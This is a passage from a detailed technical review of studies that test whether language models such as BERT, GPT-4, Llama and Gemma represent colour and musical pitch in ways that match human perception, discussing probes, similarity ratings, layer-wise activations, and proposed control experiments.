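A linear probe could recover much of a chip's position in CIELAB even if the 18 word vectors v(w) were random and contained nothing about colour. A chip that 60% of people call "blue" and 40% call "turquoise" would still get a vector between those for the two words. The probe can recover the naming percentages from such mixtures, and these percentages carry a lot of information about the chip's position. Shuffling the chips' coordinates does not rule out that the probe relies on these percentages, because it also destroys the link between names and colours. The right control would be random word vectors.

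The results fit this explanation. With the word alone, BERT's Kendall correlation averaged .01 over the layers, but its selectivity averaged .73. Even word counts reached a selectivity of .72. The probe scores may therefore mainly show that people name colours in an orderly way, and RSA is the better evidence about the models, despite its low values.

### Model size, warm colours and word use

The match generally improved with model size, although BERT-medium scored slightly lower than BERT-small. The best correlation in any layer was .08 for the four-layer BERT-mini and .24 for BERT-large. Larger models have more layers, so they have more chances of one high score, but the mean over layers also rose, from .04 to .19.

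Warm colours such as yellow, orange and red matched CIELAB better than blue and green did. Abdou and colleagues connect this with a 2017 study of colour naming, which found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. The study's explanation is that the objects people care about tend to be warm in colour, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this bias also affects how people write about colours.

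They tested the idea with a measure called surprisal, which is high for a chip if its names leave a listener unsure which chip the speaker means:

S(c) = Σ p(w|c) · log(1 / p(c|w)), summed over the words w.

The probe did worse on chips with high surprisal, as predicted, but the correlations were only .12 to .17. These correlations also come from the probe, so they could reflect how people name the chips rather than what the models learned.

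Next they looked for properties of a word's use that predict how well its row of the similarity table matches CIELAB. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched worse. Words that modify many different nouns matched better, as did words used more often as modifiers. Statements like "the banana is yellow", which seem the most informative about colour, made no significant difference. With only 18 colour words, these results are suggestions for further tests.

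### Colour names that people invent

*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on a harder case than ordinary colour words. It used 953,522 colours and their names from a website where users make up the names, which range from concrete ones like "red pine brown" to abstract ones like "mysterious skyscape". The researchers scored each name for concreteness and subjectivity.

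The match was generally low and fell as the names became more subjective. FastText again performed well by comparison. Whether a name contained a colour word made surprisingly little difference. BERT's probe scores were .40 for names with a colour word and .38 for names without one.

These scores are much lower than the .75 in the earlier study, but abstract language may not be the cause. Loyola and colleagues gave the models each name without a surrounding sentence, which had produced the weakest RSA results for BERT. Each name also had its own vector, so the probe could not benefit from mixtures of 18 words. The decline with subjectivity is more convincing because the method stayed the same, but it lacks a human baseline, and people could not tell exactly which colour the inventor of "mysterious skyscape" had in mind either.

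In a second experiment, the models filled in a missing comparative, as in "rotten meat red is … than ripe red pepper", where the answer is "darker". The prompt contained up to 19 completed examples, and there were 81 possible comparatives. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right answer comes first in the model's list, ½ if it comes second, and so on. The score averaged .68 on a sample of yellows, and was about the same for subjective names as for others. So the models may be able to compare two colours correctly even when their vectors fit the colour space badly. The result is less impressive if a model could score nearly as well by always guessing the most common comparatives.

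### Asking GPT models to rate similarity

Marjieh and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each prompt, they explained that people had compared colours given by their hex codes, and they asked for a similarity between 0 and 1. They then gave the same three example pairs with their human ratings: two oranges at .76, a yellow-green and a green at .45, and a red and a blue at .02. The prompt ended with the new pair and a blank for its rating. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair before computing a Pearson correlation with the human data.

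The table shows the correlations from the journal version of 2024, each for the model that Marjieh and colleagues single out in that domain.

| Domain | Items | Model | Correlation with people | Reliability of the human averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 | GPT-4 | .92 | .95 |
| Loudness | 8 | GPT-3.5 | .89 | not known |
| Colour | 14 | GPT-4 | .84 | not known |
| Consonants | 16 | GPT-4 | .57 | .63 |
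| Taste | 10 | GPT-3.5 | .54 | not known |
| Timbre | 12 | GPT-3.5 | .42 | not known |

The preprint gives .89 for colour, with the same confidence interval as for loudness, so the .89 may be a copying error and .84 is the safer value. The preprint's reliabilities, .90 for pitch and .46 for consonants, are lower than the journal version's because they lack its correction for smaller groups, 2r/(1 + r).

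Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as on a par with people in the two domains where they could measure reliability, meaning that it predicts the human averages nearly as well as a second group of the same size would. GPT-4 could still improve. For consonants, a model that knew the true averages would correlate with the measured ones at about .79 (the square root of the reliability, .63), well above GPT-4's .57. Colour and taste have no reliability estimate, so the correlation of .54 for taste could reflect a poor model, noisy data or both.

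The confidence intervals are also too narrow. For colour, the interval runs from .84 to .85, but the researchers resampled only the model's repeated ratings, not the colours, so the interval doesn't reflect how the result might change with 14 other colours.

These correlations are far higher than BERT's, partly because the studies use different correlation measures. For normally distributed data, a Kendall correlation of .25 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about .38. The studies also differ in the colours, the human data and the models, so the remaining gap does not measure progress from BERT to GPT-4.

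GPT-4's results may not show what a model can learn from text alone, because its training included images. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained only on text, and both correlated with people at more than .6 for colour. GPT-4's correlations were higher than the average of those two by .15 for colour and .16 for pitch. If images had been the main cause, the gain should have been larger for colour than for pitch, so better training on text is a more likely explanation, as Marjieh and colleagues argue. However, the most detailed match with people's colour ratings is known only for GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 did far worse in the name-free matching test by Kawakita and colleagues.

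### Could the models have looked the answers up?

Ekman's colour ratings have been in print since 1954, so a model could have memorised them. The pitch ratings were new, which rules this out for pitch. For colour, Marjieh and colleagues changed the input to GPT-4 and measured how far the correlation dropped:

| Input for each colour | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Hex code | .84 |
| Nearest colour name, such as "lawn green" | .79 |
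| Image of the two colours | .77 |
| Words that people associate with the colour | .53 |

The names prevent GPT-4 from calculating with the digits, yet the correlation hardly falls, so calculation may help a little but isn't necessary. The image result is not strictly comparable, because GPT-4 gave only one rating per pair and had no worked examples. For the last row, GPT-4 compared the lists of words that 17 people had used to describe patches of the colours. A correlation of .53 from such indirect information suggests that associations between words carry a good deal of colour structure.

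For pitch, a model might recognise the exact frequencies of musical notes and look up their numbers in a memorised table. The researchers therefore shifted the frequencies by a tenth of a semitone, and GPT-4's correlation rose to .95.

For pitch, the model could have used a simpler method, extending the pattern in the three worked examples. These are pairs of tones 4, 9 and 15 semitones apart, and their ratings fall almost in a straight line as the separation grows. A program that converted frequencies to semitones and read ratings off that line would probably also correlate highly with human ratings. The extra similarity between tones an octave apart would be harder to reproduce this way, because none of the examples has that separation.

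*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, a 2025 paper that applies the same kind of test to numbers, explains that asking about "similarity" without defining it is useful because the model has to impose its own structure. Worked examples weaken this advantage, since they show the model which structure the researchers want.

### Naming colours in English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether the language of the prompt affects how GPT models divide colours into categories. Russian has separate common words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). The models received hex codes for 330 colour chips and chose one of 15 names for each. The 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers did the same task but saw coloured squares instead of hex codes.

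The adjusted Rand index measures how well two such divisions agree. It counts the pairs of chips that get the same name in both divisions or different names in both, and corrects for chance, so random naming scores about 0 and identical divisions score 1. Compared with people, GPT-4 scored .59 in English and .54 in Russian, while GPT-3 scored .39 and .35. GPT-4's English score was clearly below the roughly .74 agreement between the English speakers and an earlier laboratory group. For example, GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its main choice for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

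GPT-4 did reproduce the Russian distinction. *Siniy* was its main choice for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for the Russian speakers. The test cannot show whether the language of the prompt changes how the model represents the colours or only changes the words it attaches to them.

The model got worse at naming colours when it was given CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, but its similarity ratings did not get worse. The researchers suspect that it learned to name colours largely from web pages, which contain many hex codes in their source.

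### Later models and other tasks

Later studies of model answers have mostly changed the task instead of repeating these ratings with newer models. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 how strongly each of 71 colours goes with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's averaged .67 across concepts and ranged from .08 to .93. Ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at .93 on average, so GPT-4 could have matched people much more closely.

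*Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) treated two colours as similar if people, or a model, linked them with the same words. The models' colour similarities correlated with people's at .32 for davinci-002, an older model, and at up to .73 for GPT-4. The correlations for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions were too close to rank those models.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had a less favourable result when it used a language model's representations of objects to predict which objects people find similar. The predictions were right in 52% of trials, when disagreement between people limits accuracy to about 68%, and they failed most often where people had judged by colour. This is consistent with the ratings, because a model can represent orange as close to red but not encode an object's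 colour, or give colour too little weight when it compares objects.

The newest models in these rating studies are several generations old, so current ones may do better. The evidence from activations is more recent. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that other researchers have reported findings like those of Abdou and colleagues in more language models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, a 2026 preprint, compares newer models with CIELAB. It found that names with a basic colour term such as "red" matched CIELAB better than names without one.

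### What a rating leaves open

A model could give good similarity ratings without having a colour ring inside it. The prompt contains both colours, so the model could compare them only when it reaches the second one, for instance by converting both hex codes to names and relying on what people write about those names. Marjieh and colleagues' controls show that GPT-4 can produce such ratings without the digits of the hex codes, but they don't show which method it uses when the digits are present.

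Drawing a map from the ratings does not settle this either, since MDS produces one from any table. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky disputed that distances in a space can represent even people's similarity judgements. GPT-4's explanations of its ratings are no better evidence. It mentioned hue in 35% of its explanations for colours and brightness in 36%, but it could have produced these words whatever process led to the ratings.

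## At which layers does colour structure appear, and where does it weaken?

Two groups, Singh and Chopra (preprint, May 2026) and Loyola and colleagues (preprint, October 2026), have looked for colour structure in the activations themselves. Both report that the match with human colour data weakens towards the last layer, but they differ on the early layers. Singh and Chopra describe colours that are disordered in the first layers and form a ring later. Loyola and colleagues found the best match at layer 0, before the model had done any processing, in most of the models for which they ran a control with smaller samples.

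The two designs differ in nearly every choice:

| | Singh and Chopra | Loyola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B, Qwen-3-4B | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, PaliGemma2-3B |
| Text for each colour | Hex code at the end of a short sentence | Colour name alone |
| Vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Reference | People's similarity ratings | Distances in CIELAB |
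| Score | RSA and Procrustes | CKA |
| Best match | Early to middle layers | Layers 0 to 6 |
| After the peak | Weakens, with a brief recovery in Qwen | Falls by about 80% |

No model appears in both studies, but Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related and both have 32 layers, so a difference between models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both papers are also new. Singh and Chopra's is listed on the website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, but it is unclear from the listing whether the paper belongs to the main conference or to a workshop, where reviewing is usually lighter.

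### A ring from hex codes

Singh and Chopra show maps from three layers of Llama-3-8B beside the human map: an early layer, the layer with the best match and the last layer. In the early layer, the colours form scattered fragments. The ring is clearest at the layer with the best match and has lost much of its shape by the last one. The other models follow roughly the same pattern. In Qwen-3-4B, the match recovers briefly in the deeper layers before falling again, which Singh and Chopra report but cannot explain.

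The recovery in Qwen's curve may be noise. Singh and Chopra show bootstrap intervals for colour only for Llama-3-8B, so there is no estimate of how much Qwen's curve would change with different colours. They also plot the scores without printing the values, so readers cannot tell whether the peaks are higher or the falls steeper than in other studies.

Singh and Chopra also do not state how many colours they used. Their source, the collection of Marjieh and colleagues, has human ratings for only Ekman's 14 colours. Marjieh and colleagues also drew a map with 23 colours, but they interpolated the additional colours and obtained the similarities from GPT-4. If Singh and Chopra used the larger set, their reference similarities would come from GPT-4 rather than from people.

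A layer could arrange vivid colours in a clear ring without representing how they look, because their red, green and blue values already form a loop. Adding green to red (255, 0, 0) gives yellow (255, 255, 0), and removing red then gives green (0, 255, 0). Similar steps lead to cyan, blue, magenta and back to red. A layer that held only each colour's three numbers would therefore put vivid colours in the right order around a ring. Singh and Chopra compare the layers only with the human data, so they cannot rule this out.

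To represent the three numbers, the model has to interpret digits in base 16. Singh and Chopra's examples of how three models continued the prompts suggest that models can do this. For #9B081A, the continuations included "maroon" and the shares 60% red, 3% green and 10% blue (the correct shares are 61%, 3% and 10%). The models did worse with lightness, which was given as 12.7% in one continuation, when the correct value is about 32%. But the models generated these phrases over several steps after the prompt, so the decoded values need not have been present in the vector of the prompt's last token.

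### Colour names match best near the start

Loyola and colleagues used two sets of colour names written by people. The main set comes from a controlled naming study in many languages and contains 8,521 names, of which 4,677 are English. These are mostly plain descriptions such as "dark green" and "dull teal", with a few like "shark skin", and they average about two words. The second set contains 21,364 names in six languages, made up by users of a website. Names like "garden's darkest night" are typical, and many do not mention a colour. Both sets cover the whole range of hues, and every name comes with the CIELAB coordinates of its colour.

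For both the English names in the first set and the made-up names, CKA peaked between layers 0 and 6, depending on the model, and had dropped by about 80% by the last layer. The best scores were only around .2.

The third set is 122 Munsell chips, standardised colour samples with measured CIELAB coordinates. The match was higher for these chips and fell less with depth. The table shows the sample-size control, averaged over five random draws of 122 English names. The last two columns are calculated from the printed scores, and the final one uses the separate test with up to 1,000 English names.

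| Model | Peak layer | Peak score | Last-layer score | Fall, 122 names | Fall, up to 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | .26 | .09 | 65% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | .25 | .17 | 33% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | .24 | .14 | 42% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | .24 | .10 | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | .20 | .08 | 61% | 88% |

All five models still score lower at the last layer than at the peak. The smallest drop, in Gemma-2-9B, is .085, while the standard deviation of the peak scores across draws is at most .03, so the drop does not depend on which names were drawn.

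The falls of 33% to 65% probably understate the change, though, because CKA is biased upward in small samples, and this bias makes up a larger part of a low score than of a high one. Reducing the sample from 1,000 names to 122 raised the last-layer scores by .05 to .07 but the peak scores by only .01 to .05. The larger sample gives the better estimate, 56% to 88%, which is compatible with the figure of about 80%.

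This control omits PaliGemma2-3B, the only model in the study that also learned from images. PaliGemma2-3B builds on Gemma-2-2B, so comparing the two could have suggested whether training on images changes how the match varies across layers.

### What a peak at layer 0 means

In the control run by Loyola and colleagues, three of the five models peaked at layer 0 in every draw, and Gemma-2-2B peaked at layer 1. Gemma-2-9B's peak layer averaged 4.4 with a standard deviation of 4.2, so it moved by several layers from one draw to another, probably because several layers score about equally well. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the match peaks in intermediate layers.

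Layer 0 contains only the embeddings, so with mean pooling the vector for "dark green" is the average of the vectors for "dark" and "green". A peak at layer 0 means that none of the 28 or 32 later layers improved on an average of word vectors, at least when the match with CIELAB is measured by CKA. This agrees with the near tie between fastText's fixed word vectors and BERT.

Some of the match at layer 0 comes from shared words. Suppose a model gave "dark", "light", "green" and "blue" vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, so that they held no information about colour. The cosine dissimilarity of "dark green" and "light green" would be .5, because they share one of their two words. "Light green" and "dark blue" share no word, so their dissimilarity would be 1. The two greens would therefore lie closer together than the green and the blue, as they usually do in CIELAB.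 "Dark green" and "dark blue" would also have a dissimilarity of .5, which partly fits CIELAB, since both are dark and lightness is one of its three axes.

Real embeddings may reflect more than the words that colour names share. In BERT, for example, violet lies near purple and far from olive, although the words are different. One could find out how much more they reflect by leaving out all pairs of names that have a word in common. If names with "red" are still closer to names with "orange" than to names with "green", the embeddings themselves reflect relations between colours.

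### Names with a basic colour term

Loyola and colleagues split the English names into 2,916 that contain a basic colour term, such as "bright red", and 1,761 that do not, such as "dull teal". They used 11 basic terms: white, black, grey, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink and orange.

| Model | Peak score, with a basic term | Peak score, without | Last-layer score, with | Last-layer score, without |
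|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | .40 | .10 | .16 | .06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .36 | .09 | .13 | .05 |
| Mistral-7B | .37 | .09 | .07 | .04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .31 | .07 | .06 | .03 |

Loyola and colleagues report that colour structure at its peak is three to four times as strong for names with a basic colour term as for names without one. In this table, the ratio is about four for every model. Gemma-2-2B gave a similar ratio, but on only 27 names of each kind. At the last layer, the ratio falls to between about two and three, because names with a basic term lose 60% to 81% of their colour structure, compared with 40% to 61% for the others.

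Loyola and colleagues conclude that perceptual structure appears mainly when language names a standard colour category outright. The result fits that view, but it also fits two simpler explanations. First, the hundreds of names that contain "green" share a token as well as a region of CIELAB. Second, people may disagree more about some names than others. If they would pick quite different colours for "shark skin" but similar ones for "bright red", the coordinates attached to "shark skin" are partly arbitrary, and no model could match them well. To measure this disagreement, a second group of people could choose a colour for each name, and the model's score could be compared with how well the two groups agree.

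The split also changes the peak layer. For names with a basic term, all the models peaked at layer 0 or 1. For names without one, the peak came at layer 3 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 6 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 27 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Curves this low can peak almost anywhere, so layer 27 in particular may mean little. Still, one would expect a later peak if the model has to work out the colour. The average of "shark" and "skin" at layer 0 includes no colour word, and only later layers can combine the two into a greyish shade.

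### Why the Munsell profile is flatter

Using equal numbers of items removed much of the difference in height between the English names and the Munsell chips, but not the difference in shape. The match for the chips still weakened less in the late layers, and some models peaked in the middle layers.

This is hard to interpret because Loyola and colleagues do not say what text the models received for each chip. If the text was the chip's Munsell code, such as "5R 4/14" for a vivid red, the models had to decode letters and numbers, and a peak after the first few layers would be unsurprising. The 122 items may instead be colour terms, because people used exactly 122 different terms to describe 330 Munsell chips in the American naming experiment that Abdou and colleagues used. If so, the Munsell test compares mostly single colour words, and the flatter profile could simply mean that single words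 keep their colour structure longer than phrases do.

### A hex code starts as digits

The text given to the model can also explain much of the disagreement between the two main studies. The hex code #9B081A spreads its colour across several tokens. Tokenizers vary, but one that keeps up to three decimal digits together would split the code into #, 9, B, 081 and A. At layer 0, the last token's vector would then be the embedding of "A", the second digit of the blue value. Changing that digit alters blue by at most 15 out of 255. Every other code that ends in the token "A" has the same last-token vector at this layer, whatever its colour.

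As with the pitch prompts that all end in "Hz", the match therefore has to start low and can only rise once attention has brought in information from the other digits. Spectral colours are a partial exception, because the last token alone could separate one side of the ring from the other. Vivid reds, oranges and yellows contain no blue, so their codes end in 00, while the codes of vivid blues end in FF.

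The averaged vector for "dark green", by contrast, includes the colour word from the start, so the match can be high immediately. Each later layer adds information about grammar, context and likely next words, most of it unrelated to the colour. An early peak for a plain colour name is therefore a product of the design, just like the slow start for a hex code.

The need to collect the digits explains only the low start. A single layer of attention could already copy the other digits to the last token, but the digits are not yet a colour. When red is the largest of the three values, the standard formula for hue is

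hue = 60° × (green − blue) / (largest − smallest).

For #9B081A, the formula gives 60° × (8 − 26) / (155 − 8), or about −7°, a red that leans slightly towards purple. To use the formula, the model would have to read 08 as one number, separate from the 1 that the tokenizer grouped with it, and then compare the red, green and blue values. It may well use another method, such as drawing on what it learned from web pages that show similar codes next to colour names. Either method involves more than copying and could plausibly take several layers. So if the match keeps rising well beyond the first layers, as Singh and Chopra's description suggests, the later rise is better evidence of computation than the early rise.

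The way numbers are written can affect the distances between a model's activations for them. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) applied RSA to six models' activations for ordinary numerals. A formula based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms fitted the distances better when it included an extra gap where the number of digits changes, as between 9 and 10. Hex codes always have six digits, but close values can still look very different. For example, 0F and 10 stand for 15 and 16 but differ in both digits, while 10 and 20 are 16 units apart but differ in only one. If models treat hex digits as they treat numerals, some of the mismatch with human ratings comes from the notation rather than from a poor representation of colour.

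### Would a different reading be enough?

The difference in reading could also explain the different profiles, even if the input had no effect. Loyola and colleagues' comparison of the two readings on the same English names is a partial test of this. With last-token reading, the peak moved from layer 0 to layer 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed at layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and at layer 1 in both Gemma models. Changing the reading alone thus hardly delayed the peak, probably because the last token of an English colour name is often the colour word itself, as in "dark green".

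Only Llama and Qwen scored high enough with this reading for their peaks to mean much. Loyola and colleagues attribute the other three models' low scores to token position and prompt format, but neither can explain the scores at layer 0. The models add position information only within attention, so the vector at layer 0 depends only on which token comes last. Qwen reached .23 at this layer and Mistral only .04, although both received the same names.

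Mistral's smaller vocabulary may partly explain its low last-token score, since its tokenizer cuts more words into fragments, and a fragment such as "oise" from "turquoise" has no clear colour. However, Gemma-2-2B scored even lower than Mistral, although Gemma's vocabulary is larger than Qwen's. A programming error could also explain the low scores. When software processes several texts at once, it extends the short ones with filler tokens, on the left for some models and on the right for others. A program that expects the filler on the wrong side would read the wrong token. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but it would be easy to check, and the low last-token scores should not be treated as a property of the models until someone does.

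### Flatter profiles in BERT

In the older study of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, Abdou and colleagues took a third kind of reading, averaging the vector at the colour word's position over many sentences. They reported how much the scores varied from layer to layer but did not discuss peaks. With the template sentences, the standard deviation was only .03 for BERT, whose Kendall correlation averaged .19, and .04 for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The ranking of the colour words from best to worst matched was also largely the same in all layers.

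A standard deviation of .03 is consistent with a sharp drop in the last layer, but not with a long decline like the one in the newer models. The difference may arise because BERT learned to predict a hidden word at that word's own position, so its late layers still have to represent that word. The newer models learned to predict the next word, so at the position of "red", their late layers have to help predict what follows. The comparison is rough because the studies also differ in model size, score and number of colours, but it suggests that a late decline is not inevitable in transformers.

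### An experiment to separate input format from computation

To find out how much of each profile comes from the input, a researcher could test the same colours in the same models with both formats and both readings. They could choose at least 100 colours for which people agree on a name and put them into matching sentences, such as "The color dark red is" and "The color #9B081A is". The first reading would use the last token, which is the same word in both sentences and so contains nothing about the colour at layer 0. The second would average over only the tokens of the name or code.

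If the account given above is right, the four profiles should begin as follows:

| Input | Average over the colour's tokens | Last token ("is") |
|---|---|---|
| Colour name | High from layer 0 | No match at layer 0, then a quick rise |
| Hex code | Low at layer 0, then a rise as the model decodes the digits | No match at layer 0, then a slower rise |

The difference between the two rows in the last column is the most useful result. Attention has to carry the colour to the final word in both cases, so any extra delay for hex codes would roughly equal the number of layers the model needs to decode them. If both formats peaked at the same middle layer, a shared stage of processing would be the better explanation. If hex codes never matched better than plain red-green-blue distances do, the ring would only reflect the structure of the code.

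All four profiles should use the same score and the same human data. Loyola and colleagues also computed Spearman correlations with CIELAB, so reporting these for every layer would make their results more comparable with Singh and Chopra's RSA. Each layer should also have a shuffled baseline and, for the colour names, an alternative table based on the words they share.

The same recordings would allow a test that needs no human data. At each layer, the researcher would correlate the distances between the names with the distances between the codes. Names and codes share almost no tokens, so spelling could not explain a high correlation. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings matched people's almost as well with names as with codes, so it is plausible that a capable model arranges both similarly at some layer. A rise in the correlation would show where this happens.

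## Does pitch form a line, an arc or a helix inside the model?

A model can group similar tones more easily than similar colours, because it has to decode hex codes first, while frequencies in hertz such as 440 and 466 are already close as numbers. Singh and Chopra report that tones form a smooth arc in the middle layers. The order of the tones along the arc agrees with human hearing, but sorting the numbers by size would produce the same order. Octaves can distinguish human-like pitch structure from numerical sorting, because people hear tones an octave apart as especially alike, while their frequencies, such as 261.63 and 523.25, are not especially close as numbers.

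### An arc in the middle layers

Singh and Chopra prompted the same four models they used for colour with "The description of sound of musical tone", followed by a frequency such as 261.63 Hz. The last token is always "Hz", so every dissimilarity at layer 0 is zero and the rank correlation with the human ratings is undefined.

They found only a weak, partial order in the early layers. In the intermediate layers, the frequencies formed a smooth arc with no separate clusters, and later layers deformed the arc. They show maps for Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-7B and score profiles for all four models, but bootstrap intervals only for Qwen. In their overview of the four domains, pitch peaks later than taste but earlier than colour and emotion.

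The models can link these frequencies to notes. When Singh and Chopra let them continue the prompt, their continuations included the correct names "middle C" for 261.63 Hz and "C sharp" for 554.37 Hz. A model that encodes both a note's name and its height has the information needed to form a helix. Singh and Chopra also drew three-dimensional maps, which could show a helix, but their text mentions neither a helix nor a test of octave pairs.

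### What a helix predicts

Suppose a helix has a radius of 1, turns by 30 degrees per semitone and rises by .05 per semitone. The distance between two tones k semitones apart is then

√[ (2 sin(15k°))² + (.05k)² ].

The first term is the distance across the circle, and the second is the difference in height. The table compares this helix with a straight line with the same rise and a half-circle of radius 1. The 25 tones of the human data are evenly spaced along the half-circle.

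| Semitones apart | Helix | Straight line | Half-circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | .05 | .13 |
| 6 | 2.02 | .30 | .77 |
| 11 (major seventh) | .76 | .55 | 1.32 |
| 12 (octave) | .60 | .60 | 1.41 |
| 13 | .83 | .65 | 1.50 |
| 24 (two octaves) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

On the helix, a note is closer to the note an octave above it than to the note a seventh above it, and much closer than to the tone halfway up the octave. On the line and the half-circle, the distance between two notes always increases with the interval between them.

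On a helix, notes an octave (12 semitones) apart are closer than notes a major seventh (11 semitones) apart only if the helix rises by less than about 1.3 times its radius per turn. But however steep the helix, the distance at 12 semitones is always below the average of the distances at 11 and 13. On a line the two are equal, and on the half-circle they differ by less than .01. A simple test could therefore average a layer's dissimilarities at each separation and check whether the value at 12 is below the average of the values at 11 and 13.

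Singh and Chopra's scores cannot replace this test. Of the 300 pairs of tones, only 13 are an octave apart and one is two octaves apart, so a layer could get a high RSA score even if it represents the octave like any other interval. The Procrustes score compares two-dimensional maps, but a helix needs three dimensions.

### The octave in GPT ratings

Marjieh and colleagues ran this kind of test, but on GPT models' similarity ratings. They averaged the ratings at each pitch separation and found the same spike at 12 semitones as in the human data.

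For GPT-3, they also replaced each pair's rating with the average rating of all pairs the same number of semitones apart, then made a three-dimensional MDS map from these averages. The map showed a helix with one turn per octave. Averaging makes the helix look more regular than the raw ratings would, but it cannot create a spike at 12 semitones, so the octave effect must already be in the ratings.

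As with colours, a rating prompt contains both items, so the model can compare them directly. It could use the fact that 523.25 is twice 261.63, and GPT-4's explanations did mention octaves and frequency ratios. In the layer study, each prompt contains only one tone, so an octave effect would mean that the vectors for tones an octave apart are close even when the model processes each tone separately. The spike in the ratings isn't evidence that they are.

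### Why an ordered series bends

MDS often turns an ordered series into an arc even when the items have no curved structure. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) traces its discovery to David Kendall, who came across it in 1970 while working on how archaeologists put finds in order.

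Their example is the voting record of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The distance d between two members was roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. Because this measure is most meaningful for members who vote alike, they converted it to 1 − exp(−d), which grows more slowly as d increases. MDS then produced two horseshoes, one for each party. They also worked out the case of points evenly spaced on a line, where MDS returns the line from the exact distances but a curve from the converted ones.

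Three tones are enough to show why. Suppose A, B and C lie in a row, each one unit from the next. The conversion gives a dissimilarity of .63 for A and B, .63 for B and C, and .86 for A and C. On a straight line, A and C would have to be 1.26 apart. The three dissimilarities instead form a triangle with an angle of about 86 degrees at B, so the row must bend. In a longer series, many small bends add up to an arc.

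The human and model arrangements of the tones could both bend for this reason. The human ratings cannot fall below zero, so the differences between distant tones cannot keep growing. In the model, dissimilarity would level off if distant tones had little in common beyond the wording that all the prompts share. Singh and Chopra's Isomap maps don't settle the matter, because Isomap measures distance along chains of neighbours, which tends to straighten an arc and would also unroll a helix unless tones an octave apart counted as neighbours.

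A good fit between two such maps is therefore weak evidence that they have the same shape. A straight row of 25 evenly spaced tones gets a Procrustes score of about .90 against the same tones on a half-circle, whereas unrelated maps of 25 points average .24. The arc is evidence that the middle layers put the tones in order, but not that they represent how the tones sound.

### Sorting numbers by size

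The order could come from the numbers alone, since a layer might arrange 261.63, 293.66 and 329.63 the same way whether they are frequencies or prices.

Human pitch follows the ratio of frequencies, so sorting them by size would not be quite enough to match it. C4 and C5 differ by 262 hertz, and so do G5 and C6, but the first pair is 12 semitones apart and the second only 5. A model with evenly spaced numbers would place the notes in each pair the same distance apart. To fit the human data well, it would have to compress large numbers, ideally on a logarithmic scale.

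Language models do seem to compress numbers in this way. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, using sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity", none of which mentions sound. In the best layers of an instruction-trained Llama-3-8B, the RSA correlation was .93 to .96 with differences between logarithms but only .51 to .69 with plain differences. Correlations were also higher with logarithmic differences in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3-8B without instruction training, apparently the version that Singh and Chopra tested, the logarithmic correlation reached .95.

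Cacioli's paper is a single-author preprint, and he acknowledges that RSA cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth forms of compression. That matters little here, since a similar compression would also fit pitch quite well. The difference in range matters more, because his largest number is 1,000 times the smallest, while the highest tone in the human data has only four times the frequency of the lowest. Logarithmic and even spacing differ much less over the smaller range, so his result makes the number explanation plausible but does not show that it accounts for the tones.

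A second study, *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the pitch experiment in that it also reads the token after the number. It gave models a few examples in which a number equals itself, then a new number and an equals sign, and recorded the vector at that final equals sign. It then projected the vectors onto their main direction of variation and checked whether the numbers were in order.

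| Model | Layer | Rank correlation with number size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | .97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | .96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | .41 |

So information about size can reach the next token within a few layers, although it doesn't dominate in every model. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random strings of letters, with longer strings standing in for larger numbers. The correlation dropped to .45 in Llama-2-7B but was still .89 in Mistral-7B, so much of the order in Mistral could reflect the length of the numbers rather than their size. Length cannot explain the pitch result, because all the tones except the highest have three digits before the decimal point.

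### Numbers as strings of digits

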